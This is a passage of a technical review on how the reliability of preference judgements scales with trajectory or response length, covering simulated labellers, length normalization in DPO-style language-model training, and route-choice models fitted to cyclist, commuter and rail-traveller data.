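| Ant | Improves | Improves | Flat | Gets worse |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Gets worse | Flat | Gets worse |
| Swimmer | Improves | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse |

The entries show how final reward per step changes as the horizon lengthens. In every task, SP3O beat the other methods at the longest horizon with at least one of its three segment lengths. In a test of training a language model to produce less toxic text, SP3O compared single sentences, while Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations. As the continuations got longer, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, but the other two methods reached it later.

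These results do not show that people's answers, or the Boltzmann model's, become less useful over long trajectories. For the whole-trajectory methods in the robot tasks, Assmus and colleagues set β to 10/H, where H is the horizon. The same gap in average reward per step therefore gives the same preference probability at every horizon, so a longer horizon does not by itself saturate the probabilities. In the language task, the labels came from a fixed threshold on toxicity scores, without Boltzmann noise. The methods that got worse must have done so for other reasons, such as the difficulty of working out which of many actions earned a preference.

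SP3O also received many more answers than Online DPO or P3O. The robot experiments equalized the number of steps shown, so at a horizon of 1,000, the 45 trajectory pairs in each round correspond to 9,000 pairs of five-step segments. The simulated judge answered 50 times for each pair, giving 450,000 answers per round for segments and 2,250 for whole trajectories. Each answer about a segment also reflected the actual rewards that followed it, which the count of steps shown does not include. Human raters would need far more time for the shortest segments than this count suggests, because making sense of any clip takes time, however short it is.

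### What simulated labellers assume

Nearly all these experiments used simulated labellers, and the rule that generated the answers determined in advance how reliability depends on length. With β fixed at 1, as in the noisy runs by Knox and colleagues and the binary feedback of Du and colleagues, answers become more predictable as sums grow. If such an experiment finds that a certain length works best, that result is partly due to the formula. With β = 10/H, reliability stays the same for a given gap in average reward. Noiseless labels are perfectly reliable at every length.

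*To Go Far, Go Together* models a noisy labeller with a constant β who discounts backwards from the end of a segment, so the last steps count most. Lengthening a segment beyond the effective horizon then adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, and the labeller's reliability levels off.

The choice of rule for β affects how informative long segments are. The rules β = 1 and β = 10/T agree at ten minutes. At 100 minutes, for the passenger with a per-minute gap of 0.1, an answer yields 0.45 units of information if the labeller has β = 1 and 19.7 if the labeller has β = 10/T. A designer who tested segment lengths with the first labeller would avoid 100-minute clips because the answers are too predictable. A designer who tested with the second would find them as informative as ten-minute clips and avoid them only because they take ten times as long to watch.

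## Length normalization

A simulated labeller whose β is 10/T behaves exactly like one who compares average rewards per step with a coefficient of 10. When both options last T steps, the difference between their averages is the difference between their returns divided by T. For any coefficient b,

b × (difference in averages) = (b/T) × (difference in returns)

If all drives have the same length, averaging therefore only rescales the coefficient. For ten-minute drives, b = 10 on the average and β = 1 on the sum give identical probabilities. For 100-minute drives, b = 10 corresponds to β = 0.1. Keeping b fixed across lengths is equivalent to assuming that errors grow in proportion to length (a noise exponent of 1), so longer drives are no easier to compare if the per-step gap stays the same.

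### Options of different lengths

When options differ in length, averaging the rewards can change which option ranks higher, which rescaling the coefficient can't do. Suppose drive A lasts 10 steps with a reward of 1.0 per step, and drive B lasts 30 steps with a reward of 0.5 per step. B has the higher return (15 versus 10), but A has the higher average (1.0 versus 0.5). With β = 1 on the returns, the passenger picks B 99.3% of the time. With b = 10 on the averages, the passenger picks A 99.3% of the time. No positive coefficient can reverse either preference, because it affects only how reliably the passenger picks the higher-ranked option.

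Errors that grow with length don't reverse the order in this way. Suppose the passenger compares totals but misjudges each drive in proportion to its length. The combined error is then about 2.2 times as large as for two ten-step drives, so the effective β falls from 1 to about 0.45, and the passenger still picks B about 90% of the time. Proportional errors and averaging lead to the same choices when lengths are equal but opposite choices here, so telling them apart requires comparisons between options of unequal length. Behavioural experiments could test whether people judge by averages.

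Averaging also hides how long a task took. The van that loses 1 per step until it arrives has an average of −1 whether the trip takes 10 steps or 30, so a person who compares averages is indifferent. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the difference between the averages of two trips of any lengths, so the constant can't be inferred from that person's choices. With sums, this is true only when the lengths are equal.

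Stretches that both drives share also no longer cancel out of the comparison. If drives A and B both continue for another 60 steps with a reward of 0 per step, their averages fall to 0.143 and 0.167, so B now has the higher average. The order reverses once the shared stretch exceeds 30 steps.

Dividing the sum by a power of length, T^p, with p between 0 and 1, gives a score between the sum and the mean. For options of equal length with a per-step gap d, the log-odds are b·d·T^(1−p), which grow with length just as they do for a noise exponent of a = p. The scores for drives A and B are as follows.

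| Power p | Score of A | Score of B | Better drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 10 | 15 | B |
| 1/4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | B |
| 1/2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | A |
| 1 (mean) | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |

The order changes at p ≈ 0.37, so a designer who picks p to make reliability grow at a realistic rate also sets the value of extra length.

### The sum inside direct preference optimization

Developers of language models often face this choice because the responses they compare vary greatly in length. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the response is a trajectory and each token is a step. The probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token.

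Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the usual objective of RLHF, in which the model should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, normally a copy from before this training:

expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

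The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely the model makes them than the reference does. The weight λ is the DPO coefficient. Its literature also writes it β, but λ avoids confusion with the rationality coefficient. For a given prompt, the model that maximizes this objective gives response y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

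where π_ref is the reference model, r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ·log Z

DPO puts this expression into the Boltzmann formula for pairs. Both responses answer the same prompt, so λ·log Z cancels:

log-odds of A over B = λ × [sum of token log-ratios in A − sum of token log-ratios in B]

A token's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference.

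This derivation shows that λ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model and does not measure human rationality. It enters before any person has compared anything. The derivation fixes the raters' own coefficient, β, at 1, an assumption that Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) state explicitly in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. If β were 2, the log-odds would contain 2λ instead of λ. A developer who picks the coefficient that gives the best model is therefore tuning the product of the penalty and the raters' reliability.

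The dependence on length is nevertheless the same as for β. Suppose training continues until the model predicts the preferred response with 95% probability, which takes log-odds of 2.94. With λ = 0.1, the summed log-ratios must then differ by 29.4. For two responses of equal length, the table compares the per-token difference this requires with the difference required when a coefficient of 30 is applied to the per-token average instead.

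| Tokens per response | Gap per token, λ = 0.1 on the sum | Gap per token, b = 30 on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.47 | 0.098 |
| 300 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2,000 | 0.015 | 0.098 |

A gap of 1.47 means that a typical token in the preferred response has become 4.4 times as likely relative to a token in the rejected one. A gap of 0.015 means it has become 1.5% more likely. When the loss uses sums over tokens, a slight change per token is enough to satisfy it on long responses, but short responses need a large change per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that long responses also dominate the early updates, because each token contributes its own term to the gradient.

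The summed log-ratio also tends to rise with response length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this as a known tendency that often leads DPO to favour responses that are needlessly long and of lower quality.

### Three ways to correct for length

Length-normalized DPO, or LN-DPO, divides each response's summed log-ratio by the response's token count. Kian Ahrabian and colleagues introduced it in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) and found that it shortened responses.

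Dividing by length breaks one step of the derivation. In DPO, the term λ·log Z cancels because it is the same for both responses, but when each response's terms are divided by its length, a remainder of λ·log Z × (1/T_A − 1/T_B) is left. LN-DPO omits this remainder, which is zero when the responses have equal length. Otherwise, the averaged loss no longer follows exactly from the original objective.

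SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities:

log-odds of A over B = b × (average log-probability of A − average log-probability of B) − γ

Here A is the preferred response, and the margin γ requires it to win by a set amount. Dividing by length matters more without a reference model. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every token lowers the sum, much as every step lowers the van's total reward by 1. If people prefer the longer response, a model trained on sums has to inflate the probabilities of long responses to compensate. Meng and colleagues also argue that the average is close to the quantity that guides text generation. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the DPO-trained model gave the losing response the higher average log-probability.

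A third method, R-DPO, keeps the sum and adds a fixed amount per token to the predicted log-odds. The extra term can account for the raters' preference for longer responses, so the model doesn't have to learn it. R-DPO did slightly better than DPO in three of the four settings that Meng and colleagues tested, and slightly worse in the other.

### Do tuned coefficients differ by the length of a response?

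If averaging mostly rescales the coefficient, a good coefficient for averages should be roughly the typical number of tokens times a good coefficient for sums. Published settings allow a rough check.

In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used both versions of one loss on the same data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compared DPO with SimPO. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) report only an averaged coefficient, which they used for a small mathematics model.

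| Source | Coefficient on sums | Coefficient on averages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.005 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Meng and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.1 (range searched) | 2.0 to 2.5 | 20 to 250 |
| *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Prignano and colleagues | – | 5 | – |

The ratio of 400 is close to the average response length, which was 357 tokens for preferred responses and 366 for rejected ones. But Huang and colleagues raised the coefficient to 2.0 because dividing by length weakens the penalty, so the match reflects the conversion they intended and doesn't independently confirm it.

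Meng and colleagues' values are more informative because they searched for the best settings of each method separately. They created the data set that Huang and colleagues later used, so its average length is known to be 361 tokens. Their SimPO coefficient of 2.5 for this data corresponds to 0.007 on a sum over that many tokens, just below the smallest value they tried for DPO. The conversion therefore holds to within an order of magnitude. This comparison can't test it more precisely, because SimPO has no reference model and also has a margin to tune.

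The best coefficient depends on more than length. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to relabel the pairs for the same language model, they raised b from 2.5 to 10 and the margin from 1.4 to 3. The responses came from the same model, so a change in length is unlikely to explain the fourfold increase in b. If the tuned value also reflects the labeller's reliability, more consistent labels would call for a larger coefficient, but a single change in one setting is weak evidence for this.

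The ratio of 25 is far below the length of most chatbot responses, but the two values were not tuned together. The 0.1 comes from the original DPO work, and the 2.5 comes from SimPO. When SimPO applied a coefficient of 0.1 to averages without conversion and made three passes through the data, performance collapsed, so the paper used 2.5 and a single pass. On a response of 300 tokens, 0.1 on the average equals about 0.0003 on the sum. A prediction of 95% would then need a log-probability gap of 29 per token even without a margin, so training keeps changing the model long after it has learned the preference. The extra passes would have made this worse.

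*Limite 1B* uses a coefficient of 5 for responses that contain long mathematical reasoning, in a training setup that allows up to 65,536 tokens. Applying 5 to the per-token average is equivalent to applying 0.017 to the sum for a 300-token response, or 0.0005 for a 10,000-token response. A developer who trained on sums would need a new coefficient for each kind of response to keep the same target per token.

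### The first results on averaging

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by length by removing the division from SimPO and adding it to DPO. They used two versions of Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained the Base version on responses from various models and the Instruct version on its own responses. The scores are length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's. Length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

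| Model | SimPO | SimPO with sums | DPO | DPO with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 21.5% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 21.0% |
| Mistral Instruct | 32.1% | 19.1% | 26.8% | 21.7% |

SimPO produced long, repetitive text when the log-probability was not divided by response length. Across held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO with summed log-probabilities, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. DPO falls in between because its reference model also gives long responses a low probability, which partly offsets the effect of length.

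Some of SimPO's drop in performance without length normalization may come from the coefficient. If Meng and colleagues left it at 2.0 when they stopped dividing by response length, its effect on a 250-token response grew 250-fold, and the predictions would have saturated after very little training.

For DPO, averaging helped the Base model and hurt the Instruct model. Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to the Base data, in which preferred responses tend to be longer. Huang and colleagues report lengths of 269 tokens for preferred responses and 235 for rejected ones in the same collection. In the Instruct data, preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths.

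Similar response lengths can explain why averaging didn't help, but not why there was a drop of five points. When both responses in a pair are equally long, averaging can't change which one scores higher. It can only change the size of the coefficient and the relative influence of long and short pairs, so one or both of these changes probably caused the drop.

Other developers also reported mixed results. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO), and only LN-DPO improved on the starting model overall. Ahrabian and colleagues found that SimPO beat LN-DPO on most measures, but warned that because SimPO uses no reference model, the trained model could drift drastically from its starting point and lose other abilities.

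### Why averaging can hurt

Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that averaging made their method worse on most benchmarks. Their method multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight, which they take from the attention the model pays to that token when asked which response is better. In the main version, the weights in a response add up to its number of tokens, as they do in DPO. In the averaged version, they add up to 1. The results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were:

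| Benchmark | Sums | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |

They suggest that averaging departs from the original goal of reinforcement learning, because the model maximizes the average reward per token rather than the total. This is the conflict between drives A and B, in which a short response with a high average can score higher than a longer one that contains more of value.

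The scores could also have a simpler explanation, that averaging made the responses shorter but no worse. Averaging raised the only score that corrects for length and lowered the other three. Meng and colleagues had noted that Arena-Hard has no length penalty and may favour long answers. The coefficient is unlikely to be the cause, since a ratio of 400 instead of 361 makes it only about 11% too large.

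### Length mistaken for noise

Khorasani and colleagues found the opposite, in a method that lets the raters' reliability vary. They divide the reward gap for each prompt by a noise scale q, so the rationality coefficient is in effect 1/q and differs from prompt to prompt. They also use the strength of each preference, which the raters recorded, as a margin:

log-odds = (reward gap − margin) / q

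Most prompts have only one pair of responses, which is too little data to estimate q separately for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each model to measure the reward gaps on the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict q from the prompt.

Differences in length can distort this estimate. Suppose two prompts have the same average response length of 300 tokens, the same reward gap per token and the same margin. The two responses in a pair are either both 150 tokens long or both 450 for the first prompt, and either both 270 or both 330 for the second. The summed reward gap varies much more for the first prompt, sometimes falling far below the margin and sometimes far above it. Khorasani and colleagues prove that in such cases a fit based on sums gives the first prompt a larger q, as if its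 raters were less reliable, while a fit based on averages gives both prompts the same q.

To use averages, the paper replaces the per-response coefficient with a separate per-token coefficient. The proof matches the two at the average length, so in this example the per-token coefficient is 300 times the per-response one. The paper cautions that matching them does not make the penalty for moving away from the reference model equally strong.

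Their experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model tested averaging with and without the learned noise scale. The table shows how often, on 800 prompts, another reward model rated each version's responses above those of ordinary DPO. All four versions use margins.

| Noise scale | Sums | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| Learned for each prompt | 55.8% | 65.3% |

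Averaging alone added 1.8 percentage points and the learned scale alone added 1.1, but together they added 10.6. This would be expected if length had been distorting the estimates of q. However, each version was trained only once, each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, and a different effective penalty could explain part of the gain. Khorasani and colleagues also stress that q may reflect the difficulty of a prompt or errors in the auxiliary models, so it does not directly measure how noisy people are.

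These win rates do not correct for length, but the best version's responses were about 4% shorter than DPO's, so the benefit did not come from longer answers. It is unclear why averaging lowered the uncorrected scores in one method and raised them in the other.

Averaging does not guarantee short responses either. Prignano and colleagues chose it so that training would favour neither long nor short responses. They tested their model on seven mathematics benchmarks, with limits of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Raising the limit improved accuracy by at most 2.5 points before this training step and by 5.6 to 13.8 points after it. At the smaller limit, four of the seven scores fell after training. The model had probably started to write longer solutions, many of which did not fit within that limit. It may have learned to reason at greater length from the preferred responses in the training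 data, which came from a much larger model than the rejected ones. Without a comparison run that used sums, it is unclear whether averaging limited the growth in length.

### The number of tokens and the number of judgements

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish two lengths that the choice between sum and mean tends to blur. The token length is the number of tokens in a response. The feedback length is the number of separate judgements that the loss assumes someone made about it. In DPO the feedback length is always 1, because the loss adds up all the tokens before applying the logistic function. Their method, ADPO, applies the function to each piece of the response and then adds up the results:

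DPO loss = −log σ(λ × sum of all token gaps)

ADPO loss = −sum over pieces of log σ(λ × sum of token gaps in the piece)

Here σ is the logistic function, and a token gap is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios at the same position. The horizon of each judgement is now the length of a piece, which the developer can choose.

Suppose two responses have 256 tokens each, λ is 0.1 and every token gap is 0.1. The third column below gives the predicted probability that a piece of the preferred response wins. The last column gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates that Oi and colleagues measured for a Llama 3 model.

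| Pieces | Tokens per piece (example) | Preferred piece wins (example) | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 256 | 92.8% | 40.3% |
| 2 | 128 | 78.2% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 16 | 54.0% | 44.1% |
| 128 | 2 | 50.5% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 1 | 50.2% | 44.6% |

The size of the gradient on a token is proportional to the probability that the loss still assigns to the wrong answer. That probability has dropped to 7% with a single judgement but is still 50% with 256, so the gradient is about seven times as large with 256. ADPO thus avoids the saturation that long segments cause. Consistent with this, Oi and colleagues observed that dividing responses more finely drove the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses further apart. On two sets of mathematics problems, ADPO with 128 or more pieces beat DPO for all four models they tested, by 0.2 to 4 percentage points.

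Part of the gain may come from the stronger push rather than finer feedback, in which case DPO with a smaller coefficient might achieve some of it. The additional judgements are also assumed rather than collected. In the AlpacaEval experiment, a reward model compared each pair of complete responses once, and the loss treats the preferred response as if it had won at every position. This assumption fails when a response is better because of one correct line.

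## How human choice noise grows with length

Summing and averaging rewards imply different rates at which people's errors grow with length, and which rate is closer to the truth can't be determined from preference data made of equal-length clips. Transport researchers are better placed to find out, because their route-choice models have to cover both ten-minute and two-hour trips. Many of these models use the Boltzmann formula, with travel time or distance in place of negative reward.

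### Five minutes on a short trip and on a long one

Suppose a traveller chooses between a 10-minute route and a 15-minute route and takes the faster one 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are 1 for a gap of 5 minutes, so β is 0.2 per minute. If the routes on another trip take 120 and 125 minutes, the standard logit model still predicts 73.1%, because it uses only the difference in cost. Smits and colleagues consider this property unrealistic.

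The weibit model, which Castillo and colleagues published in 2008, uses ratios instead. Where logit adds an error to each route's cost, weibit multiplies the cost by a random factor, as if the traveller misjudged each route by some percentage. If the factor follows a Weibull distribution (hence the name), the choice probabilities are

P(route) is proportional to cost^(−θ)

The odds of choosing a 10-minute route over a 15-minute one are then 1.5^θ, and θ = 2.47 reproduces the 73.1%. With the same θ, the odds of choosing a 120-minute route over a 125-minute one are only 1.11 to 1, so the traveller takes the faster route 52.5% of the time.

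*Stochastic User Equilibrium Model with a Bounded Perceived Travel Time* (Kitthamkesorn and Chen, 2024) compares how an extra minute of travel affects route choice under the logit and weibit models. Under logit, the effect is the same on every route because every route has the same error variance. The weibit model is equivalent to a Boltzmann model whose reward is minus the logarithm of the cost, so an extra minute matters more on a short route. In the example, an extra minute changes the log-odds by 0.2 at any length under logit, but under weibit by about 0.25 on a 10-minute route and 0.02 on a 120-minute one.

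If the longer trip instead offers routes of 120 and 180 minutes, the ratio is the same as for 10 and 15, so weibit again gives the faster route a probability of 73.1%. The per-step gap and the reliability both stay constant, as they do with a noise exponent of 1. Under logit, the 60-minute gap makes the choice of the faster route almost certain.

The weibit model doesn't carry over directly to reward learning, because its cost ratios make sense only when every cost is positive. A return can be zero or change sign, and adding a constant to every step's reward changes the ratio of two returns even when the trajectories have equal length. Travel time avoids both problems because it has a natural zero.

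### Scaling the coefficient by trip distance

A simpler remedy, used by Anthony Chen and colleagues (2012), keeps the logit formula but makes its coefficient depend on the distance between origin and destination. For example, if β is inversely proportional to the time of the fastest route and equals 0.2 at 10 minutes, it is 0.017 at 120 minutes. The traveller then prefers 120 minutes over 125 with a probability of 52.1%, close to the weibit figure. The simulated labeller with β = 10/T follows the same kind of rule.

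Cazor, Duncan and colleagues point out in *A closed-form bounded route choice model accounting for heteroscedasticity* that this approach varies the error between trips but not between the routes for one trip. If four routes connect the same two places and take 10, 15, 60 and 65 minutes, they share one coefficient, so the model predicts the same odds between 60 and 65 minutes as between 10 and 15. Weibit, by contrast, gives the 60-minute route only a 54.9% chance against the 65-minute one.

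The same limitation would matter in reward learning if a person compared clips of different lengths. A coefficient set by the pair's average length could make the whole comparison noisier but couldn't make the longer clip's value less certain than the shorter one's.

### An exponent between 0 and 1

Logit corresponds to a noise exponent of 0 and weibit to an exponent of 1. Chikaraishi and Nakayama (2016) developed a model that covers both and everything in between, the q-product logit:

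P(route) is proportional to exp(−θ·L(cost))

L(cost) = [cost^(1−q) − 1] / (1 − q)

At q = 0, L is the cost minus 1, which gives logit. As q approaches 1, L approaches the logarithm of the cost, which gives weibit. The slope of L is cost^(−q), so a small increase in cost changes the log-odds at the rate

local coefficient = θ·cost^(−q)

The effective β is proportional to T^(−a), where a is the noise exponent. If cost is proportional to length, q is equivalent to a. The log-odds between two routes whose costs have a fixed ratio grow as cost^(1−q), just as the log-odds at a constant per-step gap grow as T^(1−a).

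The next table shows how often the traveller takes the faster route. Each column uses the θ that gives 73.1% for the first pair.

| Routes (minutes) | Logit (q = 0) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | Weibit (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 15 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 120 and 125 | 73.1% | 57.9% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 120 and 180 | 99.9994% | 97.0% | 89.2% | 73.1% |

For the 5-minute gap on the long trip, any q of 0.5 or more gives a result fairly close to weibit. The 60-minute gap separates the models much better. Estimating q therefore requires long trips with proportionally large differences between routes, and enough of them to include some mistakes.

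### Bicycle trips in Copenhagen

Cazor and colleagues estimated q from the routes of cyclists in Greater Copenhagen. They used GPS records from September 2019 to May 2021 and kept 4,134 trips, each by a different cyclist. To generate alternative routes for each trip, they randomly changed the length of every street and found the shortest path, repeating this up to 10,000 times. They then removed routes with small pointless detours.

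A route's cost was its length in kilometres plus penalties for steep climbs, streets without bicycle infrastructure, rough surfaces and riding against traffic. Fixing the weight on length at 1 set the scale of cost, so θ could measure how sharply choices responded to it.

They fitted the model with q = 0, with q = 1 and with q free. They also tested two additions. One reduces the probability of routes that overlap heavily with others, which addresses the problem of near-duplicates. The other gives zero probability to routes whose cost exceeds the lowest cost by more than a fitted percentage. The table shows the log-likelihood of each version. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

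| Additions | q = 0 | q = 1 | q free | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11,087 | −10,495 | −10,363 | 0.706 |
| Cost limit | −10,791 | −10,493 | −10,357 | 0.688 |
| Overlap | −10,315 | −10,206 | −9,747 | 0.624 |
| Both | −9,910 | −9,876 | −9,683 | 0.562 |

Without additions, the typical probability assigned to the route a cyclist took was 6.8% for logit, 7.9% for weibit and 8.2% with q free. These probabilities are low because each cyclist had many routes to choose from. Weibit's lead over logit is 592 log-likelihood points without additions but only 34 with both, which means much of that lead came from overlapping and implausible routes. The advantage of an intermediate q is more robust, at 227 points over logit and 193 over weibit with both additions.

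Another version with a simpler overlap correction gave a q of 0.67, with or without the cost limit. The lowest estimate, 0.562, is less reliable than the others. When Cazor and colleagues refitted the model that produced it to random resamples of the trips, the average q was 0.656 with a standard error of 0.016, about six standard errors above the original estimate. A separate fit with at most 1,000 routes per trip gave 0.641. In every model they refitted to resampled trips, q differed clearly from both 0 and 1.

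They also fitted the models to 70% of the trips and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times. The full model with q free predicted the remaining trips best every time, and freeing q gave better predictions than logit both with and without the additions. The reported test leaves out weibit, so the evidence against q = 1 comes only from the fit to the full data.

To see how much the exponent matters, consider two routes that differ only in length. The fitted models without additions predict that a cyclist takes the shorter one this often:

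| Routes (km) | Logit | q = 0.706 | Weibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 94.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 10.0 and 10.1 | 94.5% | 73.4% | 65.4% |
| 10.0 and 10.5 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% |

With q = 0.706, the local coefficient falls from 32 per kilometre at 2 km to 10 per kilometre at 10 km. Logit must use the same coefficient, 28.5 per kilometre, at both distances, so it greatly overstates how reliably cyclists notice an extra 100 metres on a long ride.

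Slightly correlated errors would produce an exponent in this range. A correlation of about 0.03 between a cyclist's errors on different kilometres gives an average exponent of 0.56 between 2 and 10 km, and a correlation of about 0.13 gives 0.71. Correlated errors are only a possible explanation, because the data contain the cyclists' choices and not their judgements of single kilometres.

The estimates may also reflect more than human error. Cazor and colleagues expect longer routes to vary more in features the analyst does not observe, such as scenery or busy junctions. If a cyclist detours through a park, the model treats the detour as noise, as it would the choice of the passenger who picked a drive for its music. A long ride gives more opportunities for such detours. Each cyclist also contributed only one trip, so if people who ride far care less about the shortest route than people who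 ride a short distance to work, q would be positive even if no individual's choices became noisier with length. Data on several trips of different lengths by the same cyclist would help separate these explanations.

### The spread of travel-time estimates

Smits and colleagues tested their additivity and scaling postulates on people's travel-time estimates instead of their choices. The variance of the estimates should grow in proportion to the average travel time under additivity (a noise exponent of 1/2), while the standard deviation should do so under scaling (an exponent of 1).

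For their larger data set, Smits and colleagues used Dutch household travel surveys from 2010 to 2012, in which people reported how long their trips on a single day had taken. The team grouped 38,106 car or motorcycle trips by pair of municipalities, giving 686 pairs with at least 25 trips each, and calculated the average and spread of the reported times for each pair.

The smaller data set came from a study of 32 commuters between The Hague and Delft. After each trip, the commuters predicted which route they would take next time and how long it would take. Smits and colleagues used only routes for which a commuter had made at least ten of these predictions, which left 407 entries from 19 people on 21 routes.

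The table gives R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

| Data | Standard deviation against average | Variance against average | Slope for standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch surveys | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Commuters | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Both data sets favour the standard deviation and hence an exponent of 1. This evidence is weaker than the R² values suggest, because the two lines in each row predict different quantities, so their R² values are not directly comparable, and squaring the deviations gives the most variable trips more influence. Smits and colleagues tested only these two relations, so an exponent of 0.7, as in the Copenhagen data, might fit as well as 1.

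Comparing the slopes shows how much of the spread does not come from one person's uncertainty. For trips averaging an hour, the survey slope implies a standard deviation of 23 minutes, and the commuter slope implies about 8. The survey figure combines trips by people with different homes, destinations and routes within the same two municipalities. Smits and colleagues acknowledge these sources of variation, along with changes in traffic and demand.

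Variation in traffic also complicates the commuter data. A commuter who forecasts 25 minutes for a quiet Friday and 35 for a rainy Monday may be right both times. Smits and colleagues cite several studies in which the standard deviation of *actual* travel times also grew in proportion to their average. If that is true of these trips, commuters with perfect foresight would produce the same straight line. The data therefore can't show how fast errors of judgement grow. Measuring that would require people to estimate trips whose true durations are known, such as recorded drives.

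Even if errors do grow in proportion to length, two routes may share some of them. Suppose the 120-minute and 125-minute routes have 110 minutes of motorway in common. The traveller's error about the motorway applies equally to both, so it shouldn't affect the choice. Weibit ignores this and treats the routes as if they had nothing in common. Smits and colleagues propose a formula in which the variance of each route's unshared part is proportional to that part's length times the length of the whole route:

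variance of the difference = s² × (T_A × unshared part of A + T_B × unshared part of B)

Here s is the ratio of the standard deviation to the travel time. For separate routes of 10 and 15 minutes, the standard deviation of the difference in travel time is 18s minutes. For routes of 120 and 125 minutes, it is 173s minutes if they share nothing, but only 55s minutes if they share 110 minutes of travel. If the traveller takes the faster of the two short routes 73.1% of the time, a logistic curve with these standard deviations predicts that they take the faster long route 52.6% of the time when the long routes are separate and 58.1% when they overlap.

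The errors on the shared stretch cancel, but the stretch still makes the choice harder because the formula spreads a route's variance evenly along its length. If the errors on the shared and unshared stretches were separate, the traveller would remain 73.1% reliable, as logit predicts. Smits and colleagues also developed models that compare only the parts of the routes that differ, and these performed better than logit-type models on simulated travellers. But the simulation used errors proportional to travel time, so the result doesn't show that real travellers choose this way.

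### Rail commuters in Tokyo

Zheng, Takayasu and Takayasu (2025), in *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts*, report values of β itself for railway commuters in the Tokyo area. They reconstructed commuters' routes using location data from about 1.2 million smartphones per day on weekdays throughout 2023.

Their cost for a route combines travel time, distance, the number of transfers, whether the trip starts at peak hours, and the capacity of the first and second transfer stations. They rescale each attribute so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, then fit one coefficient per attribute. They define β as the length of the resulting list of coefficients treated as a vector:

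β = √(sum of squared coefficients)

Dividing the coefficients by β gives weights that describe the relative importance of the attributes. Zheng and colleagues state that splitting the coefficients this way is a convention.

For April 2023, β was 1.658, estimated from 125,368 commuters and 5,908 origin-destination pairs. At that value, a commuter choosing between two routes whose weighted costs differ by 1 would take the lower-cost route 84% of the time. Over the twelve months, β ranged from 1.189 in October to 1.797 in September, with a median of 1.60, which puts that probability between 77% and 86%. Zheng and colleagues call β stable because the confidence intervals overlap and the predicted probabilities change little. They suggest that autumn tourism may explain the October low, but they do not test this.

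Stability over months doesn't imply stability over trip lengths, because each monthly estimate pools short and long commutes in similar proportions. The cost function gives some indirect evidence about length. Zheng and colleagues compared ten specifications and chose one that uses the logarithm of distance but plain minutes for travel time. Distance therefore matters by ratio, as in weibit, while time matters by difference, as in logit. Choosing between 10 and 15 km is equivalent to choosing between 20 and 30 km, but a five-minute difference has the same effect on any commute. The comparison gives only weak support for using distance ratios, because the specifications also differed in how they handled station capacity.

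Zheng and colleagues also fitted a separate β for each pair of origins and destinations. The median was 1.567, but the distribution had two peaks. They attribute the two peaks to the time of day, because crowding and delays make rush-hour choices less predictable. But the median β was 1.52 during rush hour and 1.56 at other times, which correspond to an 82.1% and 82.6% chance of choosing the better of two options when their costs differ by 1. A difference this small seems unlikely to produce two separate peaks.

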